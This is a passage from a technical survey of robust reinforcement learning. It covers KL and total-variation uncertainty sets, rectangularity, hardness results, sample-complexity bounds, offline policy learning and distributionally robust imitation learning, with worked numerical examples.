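Robust value iteration takes more computation than ordinary value iteration because of the minimisation in step 2. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that "robustness can be added at practically no extra computing cost", since in theory the minimisation adds only a logarithmic factor for their KL sets. Iyengar's timings, on random problems with chi-square sets, show a larger slowdown. With 500 states, both versions needed about 150 sweeps, and the robust one took 8.8 seconds instead of 4.7. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds instead of 136. Iyengar called these results preliminary and the code unoptimised. Both versions also have to visit every state in each sweep, which is a much bigger difficulty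 than the slowdown.

### The worst case in a KL set

With thousands of possible next states, searching a KL ball directly would be slow. A standard device of optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier, reduces the search to a single number. Instead of forbidding the adversary to exceed the radius, charge a price λ for every unit of divergence. The adversary then minimises

Σ p(s′) V(s′) + λ (Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/P₀(s′)) − r)

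over all distributions p. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

p(s′) = P₀(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / E[exp(−V/λ)],

where E is the expectation under P₀. The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse states, and rescales. As with CVaR, a probability of zero stays at zero, which is another way to see that a KL set cannot add transitions. Putting this p back into the objective, and choosing the price that makes the radius bind, gives the dual form that Iyengar derives and that Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*:

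lowest expected value = max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λr.

At λ = 0, the expression is defined as its limit, which is the lowest value among next states with positive nominal probability. The only unknown is λ, which bisection finds quickly because the expression has a single peak. Every expectation is taken under the nominal distribution, so a learner can estimate it by sampling only the nominal environment.

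In the example with values 10 and 0 and r = 0.1, the best λ is about 8.8. The factor for "upright" is exp(−10/8.8) ≈ 0.32 and the factor for "fallen" is 1. Multiplying the weights 0.9 and 0.1 by these factors gives 0.29 and 0.10. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.743 and 0.257, and the expected value is 7.4.

At this radius the KL adversary makes a fall about 2.6 times as likely, and the total variation adversary makes it twice as likely. The order reverses for rarer falls. If the nominal probability of a fall is 0.01, a KL radius of 0.1 lets it rise to about 0.08, whereas a total variation radius of 0.1 lets it rise to 0.11. The total variation adversary can add the same amount of probability to a rare disaster as to a common one, while the KL adversary can add less to a rarer one.

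As the KL radius grows, the worst case in the example falls to 5.0 at r = 0.5, 3.1 at r = 1, and 0 at r = log(1/0.1), about 2.3. The last value follows from the dual form. A fall has value 0 and probability 0.1, so E[exp(−V/λ)] is at least 0.1, and the expression to be maximised is at most λ(log(1/0.1) − r). Once r reaches log(1/0.1), this bound is never above zero, and the maximum is the limit at λ = 0, which is the value of falling. A distribution that puts all its probability on a fall has a KL divergence of exactly log(1/0.1) from P₀, so from that radius on the adversary can choose it.

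Wang and colleagues apply this to whole problems. If r is at least log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel, the adversary can force any transition that has positive nominal probability. The policy then maximises its return along the worst path possible under the nominal kernel. Even at much smaller values, the same radius can allow very different shifts in different states. A radius of 2.5 lets the adversary make disaster certain where its nominal probability is 0.1, but not where it is 0.001, which would require a radius of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9.

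### One floor, one coefficient of friction

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the friction separately at every state, even though a real floor may well have one coefficient throughout. This matters when low friction helps in some states and hurts in others.

Suppose a robot must push a crate across a room and then climb a ramp. On a slippery floor, the push succeeds with probability 0.95 and the climb with probability 0.6. On a rough floor, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95. The robot completes both tasks with probability 0.57 on either floor. A rectangular set lets the adversary combine a rough floor under the crate with a slippery ramp, which lowers the probability to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If a detour succeeds with probability 0.5 on any floor, the robust policy takes the detour, even though pushing and climbing is more likely to succeed on both actual floors.

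If a slipperier floor makes the policy do worse in every state, the assumption does not make the worst case more pessimistic. The adversary would choose the lowest friction in every state, and a single floor can have that friction throughout.

Iyengar already called the rectangularity assumption "not always appropriate" in the technical report, and gave the example of an urn whose colours are partly unknown. If the same ball is observed twice in a row, a rectangular model treats the two observations as if they came from different urns. Whether this is reasonable can depend on timing. In a road network, traffic has had time to change before a driver returns to the same junction, so a new choice of delays is plausible. It is less plausible in a data network, where packets return long before conditions change.

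A rectangular set also lets the adversary change the transition probabilities between two visits to the same state. Iyengar proves that the adversary gains nothing from doing so when the policy acts on the current state alone. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that a policy with memory cannot achieve a better guarantee than one without it in the discounted, infinite-horizon problem. The worst kernel in a rectangular set is just as bad for a robot that has identified it. With one shared coefficient, memory can help, because a robot that has felt the crate slide knows something about the ramp.

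A milder form of the assumption lets the adversary choose probabilities independently for each state, but not for each action within a state. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, distinguish the cases by which state-action pairs share unknown probabilities. If every state-action pair has its own unknowns, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If actions in the same state share an unknown but different states do not, the set is s-rectangular. If two states share an unknown, it is neither.

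Suppose a robot is in a room with two exits, one of which is blocked, and getting out is worth 10. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary block whichever exit the robot tries, so the worst case is 0. An s-rectangular set can specify that exactly one exit is blocked. A robot that always tries the same exit still gets 0 in the worst case, but one that chooses by tossing a coin gets 5 on average, whichever exit is blocked. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomise. It is also harder to compute, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) develops faster methods for a broad class of such sets. An s-rectangular set still can't link the crate and the ramp, because they are different states.

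### Why not drop the assumption?

The usual reply to the friction objection is that the worst case is hard to compute unless the set has structure. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that without structure, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, and no such method is known.

Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating a policy is easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows this with only two kernels. Take a list of positive numbers, say 3, 5, 2 and 4, and a run with one stage per number. At each stage the policy picks action A or B. Under the first kernel, A has a cost equal to the stage's number and B has zero cost. The second kernel swaps these costs. The policy's total cost is therefore the sum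 of the numbers where it picked A under the first kernel, and the sum of the remaining numbers under the second. The larger of these two totals can equal half the sum of the list, 7 here, only if the list splits into two parts with equal sums, such as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Deciding whether a list can be split this way is NP-complete.

The proof covers only deterministic policies. Tossing a coin at every stage gives an average cost of 7 under both kernels, whatever the split, so randomising makes this particular problem trivial. For randomised policies, Li constructs another two-kernel problem with a suboptimal policy that no small change can improve, so a method that improves step by step can get stuck there. Li also cites earlier work showing that the problem is NP-complete for randomised policies when the number of kernels can grow with the size of the problem.

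A designer can run robust value iteration on a set that is not rectangular, but it will solve a different problem from the static one. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) distinguishes a static adversary, who fixes one kernel before the run, from one who picks a new kernel from the set as the run unfolds. Robust value iteration solves the problem with the second adversary, which has the same values as the static problem over the smallest rectangular set containing the original. For the crate and the ramp, it returns 0.36.

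Rectangular problems can also be difficult. Suilen and Pérez show that, for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, a robust version of policy iteration runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time method for deciding whether some policy reaches a given return would also settle the long-open question of whether parity games, a class of infinite games on graphs, can be solved in polynomial time.

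### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a compromise. In their model, every next-state distribution is a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′).

The mixing weights u are known, but the factors w are uncertain. The adversary chooses each factor from its own set, independently of the others. Goyal and Grand-Clement call such sets r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors. Their simplest example has two states, one action and one factor, so both states have the same next-state distribution w. The adversary must choose one w for both states, whereas a rectangular set would allow a different one for each.

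They gave an efficient algorithm for these sets and proved that a deterministic policy is optimal. In their numerical examples, the resulting policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than a policy trained on an s-rectangular set. The approach seemed to preserve dependence between states without making the problem computationally hard.

*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) raises the main objection to factor models. If rewards may depend on the next state, only s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets allow an exact step-by-step calculation of a policy's worst case. Factor models allow it only if rewards depend on the current state and action alone, and the worst case is then the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor set.

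The two-state example shows why. From either state, the adversary chooses the w with the lowest expected next value, Σ w(s′)V(s′). V(s′) doesn't depend on which state the robot came from, so the same w is worst from both states, and requiring them to share it doesn't restrict the adversary. If the reward also depended on the next state, and did so differently in the two states, the worst w could differ between them, and the step-by-step calculation would no longer be exact. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, in general, the calculation is exact when one kernel in the set is the worst choice at every state simultaneously. Letting the adversary choose separately at each state then makes no difference.

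The factor model can still be a sensible way to specify a smaller set. The advantage in the 2018 experiments must have come from the set's size and shape, since the coupling between states had no effect of its own. But the model cannot represent the conflict between crate and ramp, where the rough floor is worst for one and the slippery floor is worst for the other. A designer who needs to represent it has to evaluate the policy on each possible floor separately. This is easy with a short list of floors, such as Li's two kernels, but no known efficient method always finds the best policy for such a list.

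### Long-run average reward

Discounting suits a task that may end soon. For a fleet of taxis or a factory line, the average reward per step over an unlimited run may be a better measure, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend robust MDPs to it. This case is harder because discounting by γ made the Bellman update a contraction. Without discounting, an update is no longer guaranteed to bring two value estimates closer together, and adding the same constant to every value in a solution of the Bellman equation gives another solution.

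Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure of disagreement that ignores such constants. They subtract the average reward g from each step's reward, so for a fixed policy V(s) equals the expected reward minus g, plus the lowest expected next value. Under their measure, the optimal update shrinks the disagreement again, provided the environment mixes under every kernel in the set, meaning that the starting state has no lasting influence.

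That condition rules out traps, which may be what a designer fears most. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example of how abruptly the average can change when traps are allowed. Suppose a stuck robot earns nothing and gets free with probability ε per step, after which it earns 1 per step forever. Its long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is 0. The discounted value has no such jump. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, being stuck is worth about 1, compared with 100 for being free.

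Wang and Atia therefore allow a different long-run average for each starting state. They compare the policy's and the adversary's choices first by the long-run average, and break ties by the rewards collected along the way. Any finite solution of the resulting equations gives the best worst-case average from every starting state, but for some sets of environments the equations have no finite solution. A finite solution always exists for sets described by linear inequalities, while KL and chi-square balls need further conditions to guarantee one.

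## Learning a robust policy from samples and logged data

Robust value iteration starts from the nominal kernel, which a designer rarely knows exactly. Usually there are only samples from the nominal environment, such as simulator runs or hospital records, and none from the other environments in the uncertainty set. The nominal samples can still be used to estimate the worst case, because dual forms such as the one for KL sets express it in terms of expectations under the nominal distribution. But a small error in the nominal probabilities can become a large error in the worst case, and the shape of the set determines how large.

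### Treatment rules for a new population

In the simplest problems, called contextual bandit problems, a decision doesn't affect later ones. Each record contains a person's features x, the treatment a they received and the outcome y. A policy picks a treatment for each x. The records don't show what would have happened under another treatment.

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) gave a robust version of policy learning from logged data. Its uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of features and outcomes within a KL radius r of the one that produced the records, so it covers changes in the features and changes in the outcomes for given features. For example, when a firm with American sales records enters the European market, its customers may differ in age and income, and customers of the same age and income may want different products.

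To evaluate a policy π on records from an older policy π₀, they keep the records in which the treatment matches π's choice. Each gets the weight w = 1/π₀(a | x), so rarely given treatments count for more. The estimated worst case is

max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log(Σ wᵢ exp(−yᵢ/λ) / Σ wᵢ) − λr.

The weight must multiply the exponential, rather than the outcome inside it. Suppose every outcome is 1 and a coin toss decided each treatment. The true worst case is 1, but multiplying the outcomes by their weights first turns them into equal numbers of 2s and 0s, so the estimate stays below 1 however many records there are. Blanchet and colleagues point out this flaw in a rival estimator.

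The gap between the learned policy's worst-case value and that of the best policy in its class shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. No method can beat that rate in general, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many records. The bound on the gap does not depend on r, but it grows as the rarest treatment or the rarest outcome becomes rarer.

Robustness also changes which treatments the policy chooses. If outcomes are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a treatment's score under the formula is μ − σ²/(2λ), so between treatments with equal means, the policy chooses the one with less variable outcomes.

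Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on 180,002 Michigan voters from a 2006 experiment, in which households received either no letter or one of four letters urging them to vote. The reward was 1 for voting, minus a penalty that ranged from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for a letter disclosing the neighbours' voting records. They held out each of 101 cities in turn and learned small decision trees from the others. At the 5th percentile of cities, the ordinary tree scored −0.110, and the robust trees scored −0.101, −0.079, −0.068 and −0.068 at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Average scores were comparable. The robust trees did better in the low-scoring cities, as intended, though the 5th percentile of 101 cities depends on only about five of them.

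They used the same data to estimate a suitable radius. When they repeatedly split the training cities at random and estimated the KL divergence between the two groups, about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. At a radius of 0.4, one of the learned trees assigned letters to almost nobody, because the reward for doing nothing varied least.

### What may shift between populations

Later work narrows or reshapes the set of distributions the policy must guard against. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, allow only the distribution of outcomes given the features to change. This suits a designer who can survey the new population's ages and incomes but can't know how it will respond, since the policy doesn't need to guard against changes the designer can observe. They also reach the 1/√n rate and prove it optimal.

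*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence, so the set of distributions it considers can include outcomes the old population never produced. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) extends the approach to treatments such as drug doses, where a recorded dose almost never equals the one the policy would give. It gives the example of a rule that works in the original trial population but may fail in young adults.

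*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) assumes that the mix of people may shift but the treatment effect for each kind of person stays the same, which is the opposite of the choice made by Wang and Ren's group. The method fits one model of outcomes and another of who received treatment. It is "doubly robust", which here means that the errors of the two models multiply. The term describes estimation, not robustness to shifts. If each error is n^(−1/4), or 0.1 at n = 10,000, their product is 1/√n, or 0.01.

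Mandal also obtains a faster rate than 1/√n in problems with few near-ties. If the share of people whose treatment effect is smaller than t falls in proportion to t, and the two models are accurate enough, the shortfall shrinks as n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.002 instead of 0.01 at n = 10,000. The method must estimate λ on a separate part of the data, because using the same records twice leaves a bias of order 1/√n that would cancel the gain. The result holds for KL and chi-square sets but not for CVaR.

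None of this helps much if the records contain few examples of a treatment. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, guard against both scarce data and shift. For each kind of person and each treatment, they estimate the worst-case outcome within one radius and subtract a larger penalty when there are fewer records. They then choose the policy that does best under the worst mix of people within a second radius. They measure both radii with optimal transport, a generalisation of Wasserstein distance in which the designer chooses how much each change counts towards the radius.

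The records need to cover only the treatments that the best robust policy uses, but they must include every kind of person, because the adversary can make a rare kind common. Suppose one group makes up 1% of the records and the uncertainty set allows its share to rise to 21%. If the records cover the right treatment equally well in this group and in the rest, then by the paper's formula, reaching the same accuracy takes about seven times as many records as it would without a shift.

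The second radius matters only when a constraint links the groups. Otherwise, the best treatment for each group is the same whatever the mix. Luong and colleagues imposed such a constraint using data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin. Their policies could give heparin to at most 30% of patients on average, weighting four patient groups equally. They trained the policies on data from most countries and tested them on 2,002 patients in Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands. The estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months was 43.4% under the robust policy and 36.3% under the same method with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points, so the benefit could be small.

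### Sample counts with a simulator

In sequential decision problems, an error about one state spreads to every state that leads to it. Most theory starts with the convenient case of a simulator that can sample the nominal environment from any state and action. The learner draws the same number of next states for each state-action pair, uses their frequencies to estimate the nominal transition kernel, and runs robust value iteration.

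In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) worked out how many samples are needed to learn a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best achievable from every state. The table gives the order of the total number of samples for S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Total samples | Per state-action pair at γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
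|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation, r = 0.5 | SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min(1/r, 1/(1 − γ)) | 20,000 |
| Chi-square, r = 1 | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100,000,000 |

At γ = 0.99, robust learning with a total variation set of size r = 0.5 therefore needs about 50 times fewer samples than standard learning, while robust learning with a chi-square set of size r = 1 needs about 100 times more. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in either case. For chi-square sets of other sizes, the number of samples known to be sufficient is still larger than the number known to be necessary.

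Total variation needs fewer samples because it makes the states more alike. From any state, the adversary can move a share r of the probability to the worst state. If V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest worst-case values of any state, then

V_max ≤ 1 + γ((1 − r)V_max + rV_min).

Values are never negative, so subtracting V_min from both sides and rearranging gives V_max − V_min ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − r)). At γ = 0.99, this upper bound is 100 when r = 0 and about 2 when r = 0.5. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples is proportional to V_max − V_min, which accounts for the factor of 50.

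The saving holds for a fixed absolute error ε. An error of 1 is 1% of the range if values span 100, but half of it if they span 2. To get within 1% of the range, total variation at r = 0.5 would need about 50 times more samples than standard learning. The saving also shrinks with the radius. A radius of 0.5 means that every second step may end in the worst state. At 0.04, the radius for the toy robot's fast steps, total variation needs a quarter as many samples as standard learning, and below 0.01 there is no saving.

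A chi-square adversary, by contrast, magnifies errors in small probabilities. Suppose a step ends in a fall with probability p, standing is worth 100, and a fall is worth 0. For r = 1, the worst-case probability of a fall is p + √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.11 if p = 0.01 and 0.076 if p = 0.005. A sampling error of 0.005 therefore changes the worst-case value by 3.4, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary problem. A total variation adversary adds the same r to either estimate, so the error stays at 0.5. A chi-square set also doesn't shrink the spread of values in the same way, because the adversary can't add a transition to the worst state where the nominal kernel has none.

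### KL sets and the rarest transition

KL sets have a similar problem with rare events. Suppose a step ends in disaster with probability 0.001. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples of that step include no disaster, in which case every distribution in the estimated KL set gives disaster zero probability. With r = 0.1, the true set allows a disaster probability of up to about 0.037, so the learner can miss the event that determines the worst case.

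The bounds that Wang and colleagues prove for KL sets therefore contain p, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. For r up to 1, the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) × (1 + min(exp(r/p), √r/p) + √r/(1 − γ)).

If r is smaller than both p and (1 − γ)², the last factor is a constant, and robust learning takes about as many samples as standard learning. The previous best bound did not shrink to the standard count as r went to zero. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the new upper bound is about 350 times the standard count, while the old one was 100,000 times. The lower bound is about 11 times the standard count, so the number of samples needed at these settings is still uncertain by a factor of about 30. With r = 1 and no transition rarer than 1%, the new upper bound and the lower bound agree at roughly 100 times the standard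 count.

The bound depends on the rarest transition in the environment, even if that transition hardly affects the return, so it may be pessimistic for a particular problem.

Once r reaches log(1/p), only the worst possible next state matters, and the number of samples needed drops to about SA/p regardless of the desired accuracy. The learner then only has to see each possible next state once, instead of estimating probabilities. For p = 0.001, this takes a few thousand samples per state-action pair.

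### Long-run averages

The low cost of total variation does not fully carry over to long-run average reward. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, replace the horizon 1/(1 − γ) with the bias span, which measures how much the starting state affects the reward collected before the long-run average takes over. Let H₀ be the span in the nominal problem and H_r the span in the robust one. For high accuracy, meaning ε below about rH₀, the number of samples is of the order of

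SA/ε² × (min(H₀, H_r) + rH_r²).

With both spans at 100 and r = 0.1, the first term is 100 and the second is 1,000, so robustness makes the total about 11 times as large. When the accuracy target is looser, the second term disappears because the nominal problem's best policy is already good enough.

This result differs from the discounted one largely because the sets are defined differently. Yang and colleagues allow a smaller radius for some state-action pairs, while Shi and colleagues use the same radius for every pair. With a common radius, the argument about the spread of values would limit H_r to 1/r, and the second term could never exceed H_r. Different radii are often sensible, as in the example of fast and careful steps on a wet floor, but they can prevent the adversary from reaching some states, which keeps the spread large.

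### Fixed datasets

A learner using logged data cannot choose which states to sample from. If the log includes every state-action pair, the results of Shi and colleagues still apply, with SA, the number of pairs, replaced by 1/μ, where μ is the least-recorded pair's share of the data. If 1,000 pairs are recorded equally often, 1/μ equals SA, so the learner needs the same amount of data. If the rarest of those pairs makes up one record in 100,000, the learner needs 100 times as much.

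With continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so counting frequencies doesn't work. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration uses regression instead, repeatedly fitting a function Q(s, a) to the observed reward plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to total variation sets and calls it robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI).

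If the worst state is worth zero, the worst-case next value is

max over α ≥ 0 of E[min(V(s′), α)] − rα,

where E is the expectation under the nominal kernel. The best α differs between state-action pairs, and a single recorded transition is not enough to find it. Suppose next values of 10 and 0 are equally likely and r = 0.5. The true worst case is 0, because the adversary can move all the probability to the bad outcome. Choosing the best α separately for each recorded transition gives 5 after a good outcome and 0 after a bad one, an average of 2.5.

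RFQI avoids this error by learning α as a function of state and action, usually with a neural network. Each round has two steps:

1. Choose the function α(s, a) that maximises the average of min(V(s′), α(s, a)) − rα(s, a) over the whole dataset.
2. Fit Q(s, a) by regression to the reward plus γ times that same expression, and set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a).

The function shares information between nearby states, so the method doesn't need repeated visits to the same state. Its guarantee relies on two strong assumptions. The environment must have a "fail state" that earns nothing and the robot can't leave, so the worst value is zero. The data must also cover the states and actions that any policy might reach, including bad policies.

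The second assumption is harder to meet, and without it a robust method can choose an action merely because the log contains few trials of it. Suppose the log contains 4 trials of one action with no falls, and 400 trials of another with 8 falls. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the estimated worst-case fall probabilities are 0.10 and 0.12, so the method chooses the barely tested action. But at 95% confidence, the fall probability could be as high as 0.53 for the first action and about 0.04 for the second. Adding the radius to these limits gives 0.63 and 0.14, so the method would then choose the well-tested action.

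Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) made this into a general method in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They first collect all the nominal kernels that are plausible given the logged data. They then score each policy by its worst-case return over these kernels and all altered kernels within radius r of them, and select the policy with the highest score. Taking the worst case over the nominal kernels guards against missing data, and taking it over the altered kernels guards against shifted dynamics.

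More data shrink the first set, which covers uncertainty from missing data, to a single kernel. The second set, which covers shifts in the environment, stays the same because a larger log gives no information about how far the environment will shift. One larger radius can't replace the two separate ones, because the uncertainty from missing data varies between actions and the designer's allowance for shifts doesn't have to.

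Double pessimism requires coverage of only one policy, the best robust one, but the log must cover the states that this policy would visit under every kernel in the uncertainty set, not just the nominal one. Even an expert's log from a dry floor may lack this coverage, because if the expert never slips, the log contains no examples of recovery. The search over policies and pairs of kernels can also take a great deal of computation, and the general guarantee assumes that the search succeeds.

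### Learning by interaction

A learner that collects its own data can try actions missing from a log, but because it acts in the nominal environment, it reaches only states that occur there. Suppose the nominal kernel never takes a robot into a certain room, while a total variation set with r = 0.1 lets the adversary send it there with probability 0.1. The room has two doors, one leading to a value of 10 and the other to 0, and nothing outside the room shows which door is better. However long the robot explores, it can only guess. A wrong guess loses 10 in value whenever the adversary sends the robot to the room, or about 1 in expectation for each step on which the adversary can do so. With a simulator that can start in the room, a few samples would show which door to choose.

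Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this obstacle, which they call support shift, can make efficient learning impossible. They remove it for total variation sets by assuming that the lowest value of any state is zero, as it is if there is a fail state. The adversary then gains most by sending the robot to the fail state, whose value the learner already knows, so the learner doesn't need to know what is in the room. The assumption holds for the toy robot that never gets up after a fall, but not for a robot that might injure someone, an outcome whose penalty the designer has not specified.

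KL and chi-square sets can't add transitions that the nominal environment lacks, so the learner can in principle reach every state that matters, but it may take far too long. Suppose a dangerous state follows three unlikely events in a row, each with probability 0.01. The nominal environment produces it once in a million attempts. A KL radius of 0.1 lets each probability rise to about 0.08, so the worst environment produces it about once in 2,000. Each additional event of this kind multiplies the ratio between the two environments' probabilities by about eight.

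He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this mismatch by the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state in an environment in the set and how often it visits that state in the nominal environment. If the ratio is unbounded, the number of interactions needed can grow exponentially. If it is bounded, their algorithm learns efficiently, though it needs more interactions as the ratio increases. The learner can't check the bound from its own experience, because it has rarely visited the states with the highest ratios. The designer has to justify the bound from knowledge of the physical system or start some training runs in those states.

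## Robust imitation from demonstrations in one environment

Sometimes the learner has only recordings of an expert in the nominal environment, with no reward signal and no way to collect more data, so it cannot compute a worst-case return. Three lines of work between 2023 and 2026 replace the return with an imitation loss, which measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's in a given state. They train the policy to imitate well even in the states the expert would visit if the dynamics changed.

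### The objective

Let ℓ(s) be the imitation loss of policy π in state s, for example the squared difference between its torque and the expert's. Behaviour cloning minimises the average of ℓ(s) over the recorded states. The robust version is

minimise over π the highest E[ℓ(s)] over all kernels P in U,

where s follows the distribution of states that the expert would visit under P. The set U contains every kernel whose next-state distributions all lie within total variation distance r of the nominal ones. On a wet floor, for example, an expert walker would slip more often. The learner therefore has to know what the expert does after a slip, even if the recordings contain few slips.

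A low worst-case loss limits how much worse the learner can perform than the expert's rule in any environment in the set. If, in every environment, the policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction ε of the states the expert would visit, the classic bound for behaviour cloning applies, and the extra loss over T steps is at most T²ε. The bound still grows quadratically with T because the objective counts only the states the expert would visit, not those the learner reaches after its own mistakes.

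### From kernels to occupancy measures

The recorded demonstrations contain no samples from the altered environments, so the methods replace the set of transition kernels with a set of occupancy measures. This replacement uses the fact that changing the kernel by r moves the expert's occupancy measure by at most r/(1 − γ).

To derive this limit, run the expert's policy in the nominal environment and in an altered one side by side, from the same starting state. While the two runs agree, the expert can take the same action in both, and the next-state distributions differ by at most r. We can then draw the two next states so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − r. By the end of step t, counting from t = 0, the runs have separated with probability at most (t + 1)r. Step t has a share of (1 − γ)γᵗ in the occupancy measure, so the two occupancy measures over transitions (s, a, s′) differ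 by at most

Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ (t + 1)r = r/(1 − γ).

Agrawal and colleagues derive the same bound algebraically. The bound for states alone is slightly smaller, γr/(1 − γ), because the runs must have separated before step t.

Both bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.01, the first equals 1. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so an occupancy set of this radius excludes nothing, and the adversary could make the expert spend all its time in the state where the learner imitates it worst. Part of the looseness comes from the term (t + 1)r, which stands for a probability but exceeds 1 after a hundred steps. Replacing it with 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ⁺¹ gives r/(1 − γ + γr), or about 0.50. No general bound can be lower, because the occupancy measure shifts by exactly that amount for a robot that never falls on a dry floor but, on a wet one, falls and stays down with probability 0.01 per step.

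The occupancy measure shifts much less when the robot can recover. Suppose an expert walker trips on one walking step in 18, catches itself on the next step, and walks on. It spends 90% of its time walking, 5% tripping and 5% catching itself. On rougher ground it trips on one walking step in ten, and the shares become 83.3%, 8.3% and 8.3%. The next-state distribution after a walking step shifts by 0.044. Ignoring the effect of the starting state, the occupancy measure over transitions shifts by 0.1. The bound r/(1 − γ) is 4.4, which is larger than any possible shift, and the sharper bound is 0.82.

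In practice, designers choose the occupancy radius directly and see what works, rather than deriving it from a kernel radius. We write r_d for the radius of a set of occupancy measures, to distinguish it from the kernel radius.

### Distributionally robust behaviour cloning

*Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, DRBC. It minimises the average loss under the worst-case distribution over states within total variation distance r_d of the recorded one.

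As with the robust Bellman equation, a dual form turns the adversary's problem into a search for one number. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, give it as

worst-case loss = min over λ of λ + E[(ℓ − λ)₊] + r_d(ℓ_max − λ)₊.

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, E is the average over the recorded states, and ℓ_max is the largest loss in any of those states, so the recordings are enough to compute every term.

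Suppose the loss is 0.1 in 90% of the recorded states and 1.0 in the other 10%, so the average is 0.19. With r_d = 0.1, the best λ is 0.1. The three terms are then 0.1, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which sum to 0.28. We get the same result directly by letting the adversary move 0.1 of the probability from the low-loss states to the high-loss ones, which gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28.

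Suppose the expert applies a torque of 0 in 90% of the states and a torque of 1 in the rest, and the policy must apply the same torque in every state. With squared loss, behaviour cloning chooses the average torque, 0.1. The robust learner treats the rare states as though they made up 20% of the recordings, so it chooses 0.2. At r_d = 0.4 it chooses 0.5, where the loss is the same in both kinds of state, and a larger radius does not change the choice.

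### Occupancy measures that an environment could produce

DRBC's adversary can choose distributions that no environment would produce. For the walker that trips and catches itself, suppose the learner's loss is 1.0 while catching and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.145. With r_d = 0.1, the adversary raises the share of catching from 5% to 15% and leaves tripping at 5%, which raises the average loss to 0.235. But in these recordings the robot catches itself only after a trip, so it can't do three times as much catching without tripping more.

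BE-DROIL, short for balance equation-based distributionally robust offline imitation learning, rules out such choices. Agrawal and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published it at a control conference in June 2026. It requires every occupancy measure d to satisfy a flow constraint, also called a balance equation:

Σ d(s, a, s′) over s′ = π_E(a | s) × [(1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ d(s̃, ã, s) over s̃ and ã].

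The left side is the share of time in which the expert takes action a in state s. On the right, μ is the distribution of starting states and π_E is the expert's policy. The bracket adds the runs that start in s to the transitions that arrive there, and π_E(a | s) is the fraction of these visits in which the expert takes a.

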